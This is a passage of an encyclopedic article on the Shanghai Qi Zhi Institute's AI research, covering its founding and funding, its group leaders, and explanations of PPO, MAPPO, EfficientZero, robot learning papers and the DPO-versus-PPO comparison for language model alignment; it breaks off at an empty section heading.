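# The AI and machine learning research of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

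## What the institute is and which research counts as its own

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (上海期智研究院) is a research institute in Shanghai that works on artificial intelligence, quantum information and related subjects. The computer scientist Andrew Chi-Chih Yao founded it in 2020 with support from the city government, and he leads it. It bears his given name, Qizhi. Its AI researchers have concentrated on reinforcement learning (training a system by letting it act and rewarding good outcomes), robots, and the theory and training of large language models. Several leaders of its AI groups also hold posts at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and some have founded or worked for AI companies, so it is hard to say which results belong to the institute.

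### Founding, status and funding

Yao spent almost 40 years in the United States and is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*. He left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004. There he started an elite undergraduate programme, the "Yao Class", and in 2011 founded the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), the department that supplies much of the Shanghai institute's AI staff. According to Tsinghua University's biography of him, he set up four more institutes between 2018 and 2020: the Shanghai institute, one in Nanjing, one in Xi'an, and the Zhongguancun Haihua Institute.

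The evidence for the month of the founding is thin. 陳 (2026), in *知彼知己*, a column on the Taiwanese news portal yam News, dates the official unveiling to January 2020 and describes the institute as a non-profit legal entity that Yao initiated and the municipal government backed, but cites no documents. *徐汇区强化科技创新策源功能“十四五”规划*, the 2021 to 2025 innovation plan of Shanghai's Xuhui District Government, supports at least the year, since it lists the institute among the research bodies that had settled in the district by the end of 2020.

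The same plan classes the institute as a "new-type" research and development body (新型研发机构), a Chinese policy term for research organisations that have more freedom than traditional state institutes. The district wants such bodies to be independent legal entities with flexible hiring. It expects them to do basic research, work on technical problems that whole industries share, and incubate companies. Start-ups that grow out of the institute are therefore part of what the government wanted from it. The plan does not settle whether the institute is a non-profit, but the column's description of it as one is plausible. Some new-type bodies have a non-profit legal form and can apply for tax exemption, according to the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality's report for 2024.

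The institute's funding is the least documented part of the public record. The commission wrote in the 2024 report that it gives long-term funding to new-type bodies that take on strategic tasks. A year later, the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality described stable support over three to five years, with a budget and a "negative list" of restrictions. Both reports list the institute among these bodies, so it very probably receives such funding, but neither gives an amount for it or names it as receiving support on the three-to-five-year terms.

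The reports are more specific about output. For 2024, the commission highlighted an AI theory based on category theory, reinforcement learning that needs little data, and three incubated companies, which it did not name. For 2025, it highlighted partnerships with Huawei, Tencent, China Telecom and the carmaker Li Auto, in fields from privacy-preserving computation to medical AI. The commission is summarizing work it funds, so the reports are useful for seeing what the city values but are weak evidence of scientific quality.

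AI is only part of the institute's work. In September 2025 the institute joined a Shanghai alliance for quantum AI whose other members include Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai established a quantum artificial intelligence alliance* (2025). Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai bets big on quantum AI with new alliances* (2025) confirms the launch and the total of 12 members.

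### The group leaders

The institute organises its research around principal investigators, who each lead a group. Yi Wu works on reinforcement learning, mainly with several agents that learn in the same environment as teammates or opponents. He also runs a group at Tsinghua University. His subject had shifted by May 2026, when two of the four research directions on the university's *OpenPsi Lab* page were reinforcement learning for large models and for agents.

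Yang Gao studies sample efficiency, meaning how little experience an algorithm needs to reach a given performance, and applies the results to robots. Huazhe Xu and Jianyu Chen also work on robots. In May 2024 Tsinghua University reported that Chen's team had won recognition at a leading conference for a framework that teaches humanoid robots.

Yang Yuan works with Yao on the mathematical structure of AI models. Their main tool is category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects through the maps between them. On *Structural Intelligence*, the page of their joint group at Tsinghua University, they say they want theory to guide the design of AI, whereas most theory only explains existing systems. Zhilin Yang led work on language models in the institute's earlier years and later founded the company Moonshot AI.

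The commission's two scientific highlights of 2024 were in category theory, which Yuan and Yao study, and data-efficient reinforcement learning, which Gao studies. Both fit this list well, although the commission named no researchers.

It is harder to establish who still leads a group in Shanghai in 2026. The two Tsinghua pages from May 2026 list Wu, Yuan and Yao at the university and don't mention the Shanghai institute, though they could also hold posts there. "Group leader" is therefore best read as someone who leads or has led a group at the institute.

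### Whose work is it?

According to 陳's column, the institute recruits principal investigators on double appointments, so they keep their chairs at Tsinghua, Fudan and other universities. This is convenient for the researchers but makes the institute harder to judge, because the same person can publish one paper for Tsinghua, a second for the institute and a third for a company, or list all three affiliations on one paper. Publication lists don't help much. Yuan and Yao's Tsinghua page, for example, has seven papers from 2023 to 2025, with authors and conferences but no affiliations.

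The simplest workable test is whether a paper lists the institute as an author's affiliation. If it does, the paper counts as the institute's work, usually shared with other institutions. Other papers by the same people count only as work by its researchers.

The 2021 paper on multi-agent PPO, which tested a standard learning algorithm on teams of cooperating agents, counts as institute research because it names the institute. The 2025 paper on AReaL, an open-source system for training language models with reinforcement learning, doesn't count because it names only Tsinghua, the payments company Ant Group and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Wu co-wrote both papers, and the second draws on the same expertise as the first.

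This test misses a project that used the institute's money or computers if the paper doesn't name the institute, and it gives the institute a share of a paper on which one author out of ten listed it as a second address. But the alternatives are worse. Counting everything that a group leader ever did would make Moonshot's language models a product of the institute. Counting only what the institute paid for would require accounts that it does not publish with each paper.

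### Reinforcement learning

Most of the group leaders' experiments use the same few ideas. An agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, then receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Researchers write the policy as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and today it is usually a neural network. Training changes the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as a full game.

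What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

The hard part is deciding which actions deserve credit. A chess player who wins after 60 moves has probably made some bad ones. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, the value function $V(s)$, to estimate the return the agent can expect from state $s$ under its current policy. An action's advantage is the return it led to minus the return the value function predicted. Suppose a win has a return of 1, a loss has a return of 0, and the value function predicts 0.6 for the current position. If the agent makes a move and goes on to win, the estimated advantage of that move is 0.4. If it loses, the estimate is −0.6. A single estimate is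 mostly noise because later moves and luck also affect the result, so it takes many rollouts for the good moves to stand out.

Algorithms also differ in which experience they can learn from. An on-policy method learns from rollouts produced by the current policy (or a very recent version of it), then discards them. An off-policy method can reuse old experience repeatedly, including experience that a different policy generated. On-policy training tends to be stable but wastes data. In a video game the waste hardly matters, because a simulator can easily produce millions of steps. A real robot takes its steps in real time and wears out, so sample efficiency matters a lot to the robotics groups.

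A further difficulty when several agents learn together is that each agent's environment includes the others, so it changes whenever a teammate or opponent improves.

### The PPO objective

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, is the on-policy algorithm that matters most for the institute's work. It addresses a problem with reusing data. Collecting rollouts takes a lot of resources, so it is useful to take several learning steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that produced the data, and after many steps the advantage estimates may be badly out of date. A large update based on outdated estimates can ruin a policy that was working.

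PPO keeps track of the drift with a ratio between the new and old probabilities of the action that the agent took:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

It then maximises the average, over all the actions in the batch, of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function forces the ratio into a narrow band. A common choice is $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which makes the band 0.8 to 1.2.

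Take an action to which the old policy gave a probability of 0.25. The band then corresponds to new probabilities between 0.20 and 0.30.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.28 | 1.12 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 | Raises the probability further |
| +2 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 3.20 | 2.40 | 2.40 | None |
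| −2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | −1.20 | −1.60 | −1.60 | None |
| −2 | 0.40 | 1.60 | −3.20 | −2.40 | −3.20 | Lowers the probability |

In the second row, the action was good and the policy has already moved well towards it. The objective stays at 2.40 however much higher the probability goes, so raising it further brings no gain. The same happens in the third row, where the action was bad and the policy has already made it much less likely. The last row shows why the formula takes a minimum. The action was bad, but the policy has made it more likely. Clipping alone would flatten the objective and leave this error uncorrected. Taking the minimum keeps the unclipped term, which pushes the probability back down.

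The clip removes the incentive to move the policy too far, but it doesn't strictly prevent this. One network produces all the probabilities, so an update for one state can still push the policy outside the band in another. The number of passes over each batch and the value of $\varepsilon$ still have to be tuned.

### How a language model learns

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict each next token in an enormous amount of text. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Pretraining makes the model good at predicting text, which is different from being a helpful assistant.

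Developers then tune the model, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same loss to a much smaller set of good example answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. In its terms, the model is the policy, the prompt and the text so far are the state, the next token is the action, and a finished answer is a rollout.

The reward is less obvious, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by asking people to compare pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model to give each answer a score $r$, so that the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

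$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. PPO then tunes the language model towards high scores, typically with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

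In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer or run the code, so people don't need to judge the solution. The reward may then be a single number at the end of a solution thousands of tokens long. Generating these solutions takes up much of the computing time, and the machines that update the model may sit idle until the slowest solution is finished. Asynchronous reinforcement learning generates solutions and updates the model at the same time. As a result, some of the data comes from an older version of the policy, which is the same kind of mismatch that PPO's ratio measures.

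## Experiments in reinforcement learning: games, teams of agents and robots

Two papers from 2021 that name the institute take opposite approaches to reinforcement learning's need for data. In the first, researchers tested PPO, an algorithm with a reputation for using data inefficiently, and found that teams of cooperating agents can learn with it from about as much data as competing algorithms need. In the second, researchers built a far more complicated algorithm that learns an Atari game from two hours of play. The institute's more recent robot experiments use data from simulators and human demonstrations.

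### PPO in teams

Industrial laboratories had already used on-policy methods such as PPO to beat top players at StarCraft II and Dota 2, but with enormous computing power. For multi-agent problems, academic researchers mostly chose off-policy methods, often because they believed PPO needed too much data.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested that belief by examining how well ordinary PPO would perform with careful settings, without proposing a new algorithm. They worked at Tsinghua and the University of California, Berkeley, and the paper lists the Shanghai institute as Yi Wu's second affiliation.

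In their experiments all agents receive the same reward, so every player on a football team is rewarded for a goal. Agent $i$ sees only its own observation $o_i$ and chooses its action from the policy $\pi(a_i \mid o_i)$, but the value function receives information about the whole game, including things the agent can't see. This is possible because PPO needs the value function only to compute advantages during training, and the trained agents act on their own observations. The researchers called this version MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) and compared it with independent PPO, whose value function receives only what the agent sees.

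They used four testbeds:

- three simple tasks with particles in a two-dimensional world, such as spreading out to cover landmarks
- 23 StarCraft maps, on which a team of 2 to 27 units fights computer-controlled enemies
- six short attacking scenarios from Google Research Football
- Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints.

All the experiments ran on a desktop machine with a single graphics processor. The researchers compared PPO mainly with QMix, an off-policy method that estimates a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team. They re-implemented QMix and MADDPG, another off-policy method, and searched over as many settings for each as they did for PPO. They copied the scores of several other methods from earlier papers, which makes those comparisons weaker.

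MAPPO's advantage over QMix comes from a few hard StarCraft maps, since QMix won more than 90% of its games on 15 of the 23 maps. The comparison favors MAPPO most on 6h_vs_8z, where six units face eight. MAPPO reached a median win rate of 88.3% there, and QMix reached 9.4%. RODE, a stronger off-policy method, is a tougher test. The table shows win rates in percent on six hard maps, first after full training (up to 10 million steps) and then with MAPPO cut off at the number of steps that RODE used.

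| Map | MAPPO, full training | QMix, full training | MAPPO, RODE's step count | RODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 9.4 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 | 39.1 | 93.8 | 96.8 |
| corridor | 100.0 | 84.4 | 93.8 | 65.6 |
| 3s5z | 96.9 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 93.8 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 51.6 | 89.8 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 82.8 | 75.0 | 96.8 |

With equal data, RODE does much better on MMM2 and 3s5z, while MAPPO does much better on corridor. Yu and colleagues count MAPPO as comparable or better on 10 of the 14 maps for which RODE's results exist, and with more data MAPPO catches up on almost every map. Some of the gaps may be due to chance, since MAPPO's results on 3s5z_vs_3s6z at RODE's step count had a standard deviation of 36 points across six runs.

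The football results look even more lopsided. In the 3v.1 scenario, MAPPO scored in 88% of attempts and QMix in 8%. But CDS, another off-policy method, scored in 77%, so most of the 80-point gap reflects QMix's poor performance in football. The corner-kick scenario is better evidence for MAPPO, which succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 16% for QMix and 4% for CDS.

In two-player Hanabi, the methods' average scores were within 0.2 points of each other. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0 out of 25, the off-policy method SAD 22.1 and independent PPO 20.8. A value function with access to the hidden cards evidently helps as the team grows. But in StarCraft, independent PPO did about as well as MAPPO on most maps, so the central value function explains less of MAPPO's success than one might expect.

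Much of the rest depended on five implementation choices. The researchers rescaled the value function's targets with a running mean and standard deviation, because returns shift as the team improves. They also gave the value function both global information and details specific to each agent, such as its available actions. StarCraft's global state omits these details.

The third choice was to reuse data less. In single-agent control tasks, researchers commonly split a batch into 32 or 64 parts and make tens of passes over it. In teams, 5 or 10 passes worked best on hard tasks, preferably without splitting the batch. When the researchers split it into four, MAPPO failed on every StarCraft map they selected for the test. They also recommended large batches and a clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ below the usual 0.2. They explain the reuse and clipping results with a plausible hypothesis, that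 learning becomes unstable when teammates' policies change quickly.

All four testbeds are cooperative and have a fixed set of actions, and almost all the agents in a team are of the same type. The researchers suggested trying competition and continuous control next. The first author, Chao Yu, later helped lead a project that involves both. In *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained teams of three simulated drones to play volleyball against each other. The paper lists only Tsinghua as an affiliation, so it doesn't count as institute work.

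The drones first learned seven skills with PPO, including serving, setting and attacking. A second network then learned team tactics by playing against earlier versions of itself. It assigns each drone a skill whenever a racket hits the ball or the ball crosses the net. In the last stage, the skills and tactics trained together. The team won 82.9% of its games on average against five other methods, and 71% against the strongest, a set of handwritten rules. It also beat the version without the last stage in 71.5% of games. PPO therefore works as a component in a competitive game with continuous control. The study doesn't compare it with off-policy learning, so the 2021 question remains open for such games.

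### Atari games in two hours

Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent gets 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours of play. Researchers usually convert its score to a human-normalised one:

$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Random play gets 0% and the human reference player, who also had two hours of practice, gets 100%.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) presented EfficientZero in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* and described it as the first algorithm to beat the human average on the limited-data Atari benchmark. The paper lists the institute as Yang Gao's second affiliation, after Tsinghua.

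EfficientZero builds on MuZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model. One network compresses the screen into a hidden state. Another predicts the next hidden state and the reward for any action, and others estimate which actions are promising and how valuable a state is. Before each move, the algorithm runs a tree search that explores 50 simulated lines of play, favouring those that look good or that it has rarely tried. How often the search tries each first move gives a better policy than the network's initial guess, so the network is trained to match those frequencies.

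With only two hours of data, MuZero reaches a mean of 56%. Ye and colleagues made three additions.

MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and search results, which carry little information per step. EfficientZero also trains the model to make the hidden state it predicts consistent with the one it computes from the real next screen. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step.

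EfficientZero predicts the value prefix, the sum $\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i}$ of rewards along a line of play, instead of predicting each reward separately. The search needs only this sum, and the timing of a reward can be hard to predict, as when a Pong player stands still and will miss the ball, but the frame in which the point will be lost is unclear. In a test on recorded Pong games, predicting each reward separately fitted the training data better but did much worse on new data.

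**Off-policy correction.** Stored games come from older, weaker policies, so their later rewards are a poor guide to what the current policy would achieve. EfficientZero estimates the value of a state as

$$z_t = u_t + \gamma u_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} u_{t+l-1} + \gamma^l \nu_{t+l}$$

where $u$ is the recorded reward and $\nu$ is the result of a new search with the current policy. The older the game, the smaller $l$ becomes, and the less the estimate depends on what the old policy did.

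Ye and colleagues then removed each addition in turn:

| Version | Mean (% of human) | Median (% of human) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194.3 | 109.0 |
| Without consistency | 88.1 | 34.0 |
| Without value prefix | 148.2 | 55.2 |
| Without off-policy correction | 147.5 | 83.6 |
| MuZero | 56.2 | 22.7 |

The paper's results section gives slightly different overall figures, a mean of 190% and a median of 116%, but the numbers in the table match those calculated from the scores for individual games. For comparison, the 2015 algorithm DQN reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% with 500 times as much data.

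EfficientZero beat the human player in 14 of the 26 games. Its human-normalized score was 1,432% on Breakout but only 2% on Seaquest and 0.1% on Private Eye.

### EfficientZero V2 and its rivals

The original algorithm has to choose from a short list of actions, which rules out most robots, since a joint can turn by any amount. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction. Three of its authors, including Gao, list the institute as an affiliation. V2 draws some candidate actions from its current policy and others from a broader version of that policy, so the search also covers actions the current policy would rarely choose. The search then narrows down the candidates. For older data, V2 takes its value estimates only from searches with the current policy and doesn't use the recorded rewards.

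V2 raised the Atari mean to 242.8% and the median to 128.6%, but the gains were uneven. Demon Attack and Asterix account for about three quarters of the rise in the mean. V2 beat the human player in only one more game than its predecessor did, and it scored zero on Freeway.

The other 40 tests were simulated control tasks, half with camera images as input and half with direct measurements such as joint positions. V2 beat DreamerV3, a general-purpose algorithm that also learns a model, in 50 of the 66 tests overall. On the tasks with image input, V2 averaged 726 and DreamerV3 averaged 499. On those with direct measurements, V2 averaged 723, slightly below the specialised method TD-MPC2 at 741, but V2 needs far less planning per action.

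EfficientZero lost its lead on the mean in 2023 to BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), which uses a large network and no planning. BBF has a mean of 225%, but its median of 92% is lower than EfficientZero's. V2 then passed both, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still lists it as the best method on the benchmark. The method in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) has a higher median than BBF, at 105%, but a lower mean, at 180%. Both figures are below V2's, which the paper's comparison table omits. V2 may therefore still lead on Atari 100k.

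EfficientZero V2 is easier to beat on computing time. In tests reported in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025), it and BBF took a long time to reach a good score, though neither was designed for speed.

Language models are a more serious challenge to the whole approach. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had one write a short Python program that plays a game, then revise it after each of up to 20 attempts. The Pong program scored 18 after about 25,000 steps, while EfficientZero scored 20.1 after 100,000. The comparison is loose, because the programs receive a list of objects with positions and speeds instead of raw pixels, and their score is from the best episode of a run. The language model's training data also very likely covered Pong, whereas EfficientZero had to learn everything from the screen. Still, someone who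 wants a good controller from little practice has less reason to start with an untrained network than in 2021.

### Robots

Ye and colleagues hoped that sample efficiency would make reinforcement learning practical in the physical world. Two recent robot papers that name the institute describe other ways to reduce the amount of real-world practice robots need.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2024) used imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, to teach robot arms from demonstrations. Their paper, *Video Prediction Policy*, appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. Four authors list the institute as an affiliation, including Jianyu Chen, who also lists the robot company RobotEra.

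One robot control system uses a video-generating model that was trained further on about 194,000 recordings of people handling objects and 179,000 of robots. Such a model has to represent what will probably happen next. Generating a finished video would take too long, so the system runs only one step of the process and reads the model's internal state, which already contains a rough forecast. A second network turns this forecast into movements. The system makes 7 to 10 predictions per second on a consumer graphics card.

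On CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot has to complete five instructions in a row in an unfamiliar setting, the method completed 4.33 on average. The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 3.65. When the researchers replaced the video model with other vision networks, the average fell to 2.58 or less, so the video model's forecast seems to help.

They also ran more than 500 trials with a real robot hand. After training on 4,000 demonstrations with that hand, the robot succeeded in 75% of familiar tasks and 60% of tasks with new objects or backgrounds, compared with 45% and 28% for the strongest rival. In tasks with tools such as a hammer or a pipette, it succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 23% for the rival.

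Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO in *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*. The institute appears only as the second affiliation of Li Yi, the corresponding author. Most of the other authors list Tsinghua, the robot company Galbot or both.

Because complete recordings of tennis matches with precise wrist movements are very hard to make, the team recorded five hours of separate strokes and steps by five amateurs in a three-by-five-metre area. One network learned to reproduce these movements on a simulated humanoid while random forces disturbed the humanoid's racket wrist. A second network learned to play by choosing among the movements and controlling the wrist directly. It trained on series of eight balls, one every two seconds, with large rewards for hits and large penalties for misses and falls.

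Without constraints, the second network tends to find jerky, unnatural combinations that still return the ball. The team therefore limited how far it could depart from the movements people typically make in the same situation. They trained the policy in simulation on eight graphics processors, varying the physics and adding noise to the robot's observations so that the policy would also work on real hardware. A Unitree G1 humanoid then kept up rallies of several shots with human players and returned balls that had reached more than 15 metres per second.

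### The limits of benchmark scores

Benchmarks are most convincing when researchers change one thing and keep the rest fixed. EfficientZero's mean score fell by more than half without the consistency loss, which is strong evidence that the loss matters. The equal tuning budgets in the MAPPO study are similarly valuable because they make its comparisons fairer. A few fair comparisons are enough to refute the belief that PPO can't compete in teams, but reliably ranking all the methods would take many more.

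Averages are less trustworthy. Breakout alone contributes 55 of the 194 percentage points in EfficientZero's mean, and without Breakout and Demon Attack the mean drops to 121%. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, warn that a few easy games inflate the mean. They prefer the interquartile mean, which ignores the top and bottom quarters of the scores. For EfficientZero's 26 game averages, it is roughly 104%. "About human level" is therefore a fairer summary than "twice human level", although EfficientZero barely learned some of the games.

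Comparing numbers from different papers is also risky. BBF has an interquartile mean of about 105% in one 2026 paper but 84% in the tests by Feigenbaum and colleagues, who did a quarter of the usual training per game step to save computing time. Their own method reached 96%, which is higher than BBF's score in their tests but lower than its score in the 2026 paper.

The size of a reported improvement also depends on the method used for comparison. Hu and colleagues report an improvement on CALVIN of 18.6% in one place and 41.5% in another. Both figures are correct, but the larger one comes from a comparison with an older and weaker method.

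Scores on a single game can vary widely between experiments. EfficientZero scored 25,558 on Asterix in the main experiment and 6,219 in a side experiment with slightly shorter training. Differences of a few percent between methods, often based on three to six runs each, are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

Success in a simulator or an old video game is only indirect evidence of how well a method will work on robots. Wang and colleagues left real-world tasks such as robotic manipulation for future work, so their paper doesn't show whether V2 can learn from as little data on real robots.

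## Theory and design of large language models

In 2021 Yi Wu and his colleagues found that carefully tuned PPO could compete with more specialised algorithms in team games. Three years later his group made a similar case for PPO in language models, this time comparing it with DPO. DPO did well on academic benchmarks, but commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to explain this discrepancy in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. The affiliations listed on the paper are Tsinghua, a company called OpenPsi and the Shanghai institute, which appears as Wu's third affiliation.

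### Two ways to learn from preferences

Both methods start from the same goal. A language model $\pi$ answers a prompt $x$ with a text $y$, and a reward model gives the answer a score $r(x,y)$. Training should maximise the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The second term penalizes the model for differing from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. PPO optimizes this objective directly, using answers the model generates during training.

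DPO uses the fact that the best possible policy for a given reward has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + C(x)$$

so every policy implies a reward. The probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, and $C(x)$ cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, this leaves the DPO loss:

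$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With this loss, the language model doesn't have to write anything during training, but the loss contains only answers that are in the data.

### The theorem and its counterexample

Xu and colleagues proved that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot find every policy that does. The first result holds because the optimal policy for a reward model implies the same reward, apart from $C(x)$. If the reward model fits the preference data as well as possible, the policy's DPO loss is therefore also as low as possible. So if PPO can exploit a flaw in the reward model, DPO can end up with the same bad policy.

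For the second half, they used an example with three possible answers and a single preference pair, in which people prefer A to B.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO optimum | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives A the probability $a$ and B the probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive, however the remaining probability is split between A and C. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.1 and C a probability of 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss, although C never appeared in the data. PPO can't arrive at this policy, because its optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor, and C's reference probability is zero.

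This depends quite a lot on the details of the example. The DPO loss reaches its minimum only if B's probability is exactly zero, which a language model never assigns, so training only moves towards the minimum. The theorem doesn't determine which of the many optima it moves towards. In the simplest model, with one adjustable score per answer, a training step on this pair raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Starting from the reference policy, it would not move any probability to C. In a real network, all the answers share the same weights, so raising A can also raise C, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

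C's zero probability in the reference model matters even more. If the reference model instead gives C a probability of 0.001, and the reward model scores C about 0.84 points above A, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the PPO optimum also puts 0.9 on C and 0.1 on A. The preference data contain no comparison with C, so they don't rule out this reward model. More generally, if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability and the reward model can take any form, the two methods have the same set of possible solutions.

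The theorem is therefore correct, but it doesn't prove that DPO is worse for real language models. In practice, PPO has the model write new answers during training, so the penalty applies to answers outside the data, whereas DPO has to rely on the network generalising well.

According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), DPO and RLHF with a reward model do equally well if the policy and the reward model are both flexible enough to represent the right solution. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO still finds the best policy, but RLHF may not. When data is scarce, DPO tends to learn less than RLHF from the same number of comparisons.

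*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) favours RLHF over DPO when preference labels are noisy. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the labels are effectively random, DPO's error grows in proportion to $\gamma$, while RLHF's grows at most in proportion to $\gamma^2$. With 8% noise, these terms are roughly 0.08 for DPO and 0.006 for RLHF, ignoring constant factors. The result requires a sufficiently large reward model, and the paper explicitly does not conclude that RLHF is always preferable.

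### Safety data and coding contests

Xu and colleagues first tested their argument on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using small networks and preference data that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of some responses outside the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated unseen responses too, but PPO's penalty kept their probabilities low. So the problem can occur even when no response has zero probability, though a toy problem can't show how common it is in language models.

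They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on SafeRLHF, a set of more than 30,000 expert comparisons of answers for helpfulness and safety. The model was trained to prefer the more helpful answer if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They scored the results with evaluation models that were not used in training, and measured helpfulness relative to a model released with the dataset.

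| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on safe answers from the dataset | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

The third row supports the idea that DPO performs worse when the model's own answers differ from those in the data. In iterative DPO, the model writes new answers in each round and a reward model labels them. This made DPO as safe as PPO, though PPO's answers were still more helpful. With the older Llama 1, iterative DPO was slightly safer than PPO, at 100.0% against 98.6%.

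The gap was moderate in general dialogue, where PPO's answers won 42% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4, DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties.

The most striking results came from programming, where the researchers replaced the reward model with tests. A program earned PPO a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. They measured "10@1k" on CodeContests, a collection of competition problems. In this metric, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem, the public example tests narrow these to 10, and the problem counts as solved if any of the 10 passes the hidden tests.

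After PPO, Code Llama with 34 billion parameters solved 22.4% of the test problems, compared with 16.4% for the 41-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode, an earlier DeepMind system. Code Llama had already reached 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning, before PPO. On the validation problems, AlphaCode did better, solving 21.0% to Code Llama's 19.7%.

The model trained with DPO solved none of the test problems, and the one trained with iterative DPO solved 3.2%. The DPO model had started to write meaningless code. It could previously solve 15% of the problems, so this training run probably broke down, and its result is weak evidence about how well DPO can work in programming.

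PPO could fail too. On APPS, another set of programming problems, a basic version of PPO with small batches cut the success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. The researchers then raised the rate to 44.4% by rescaling the advantages, enlarging the batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the trained one. Large batches had also helped PPO in team games.

The paper's most useful lesson is that a fair comparison with DPO requires good settings for PPO. Even with good settings, PPO didn't always improve results. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO reached 29.4% on the same problems, while supervised fine-tuning alone reached 30.0%.

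### How tuning has changed since 2024

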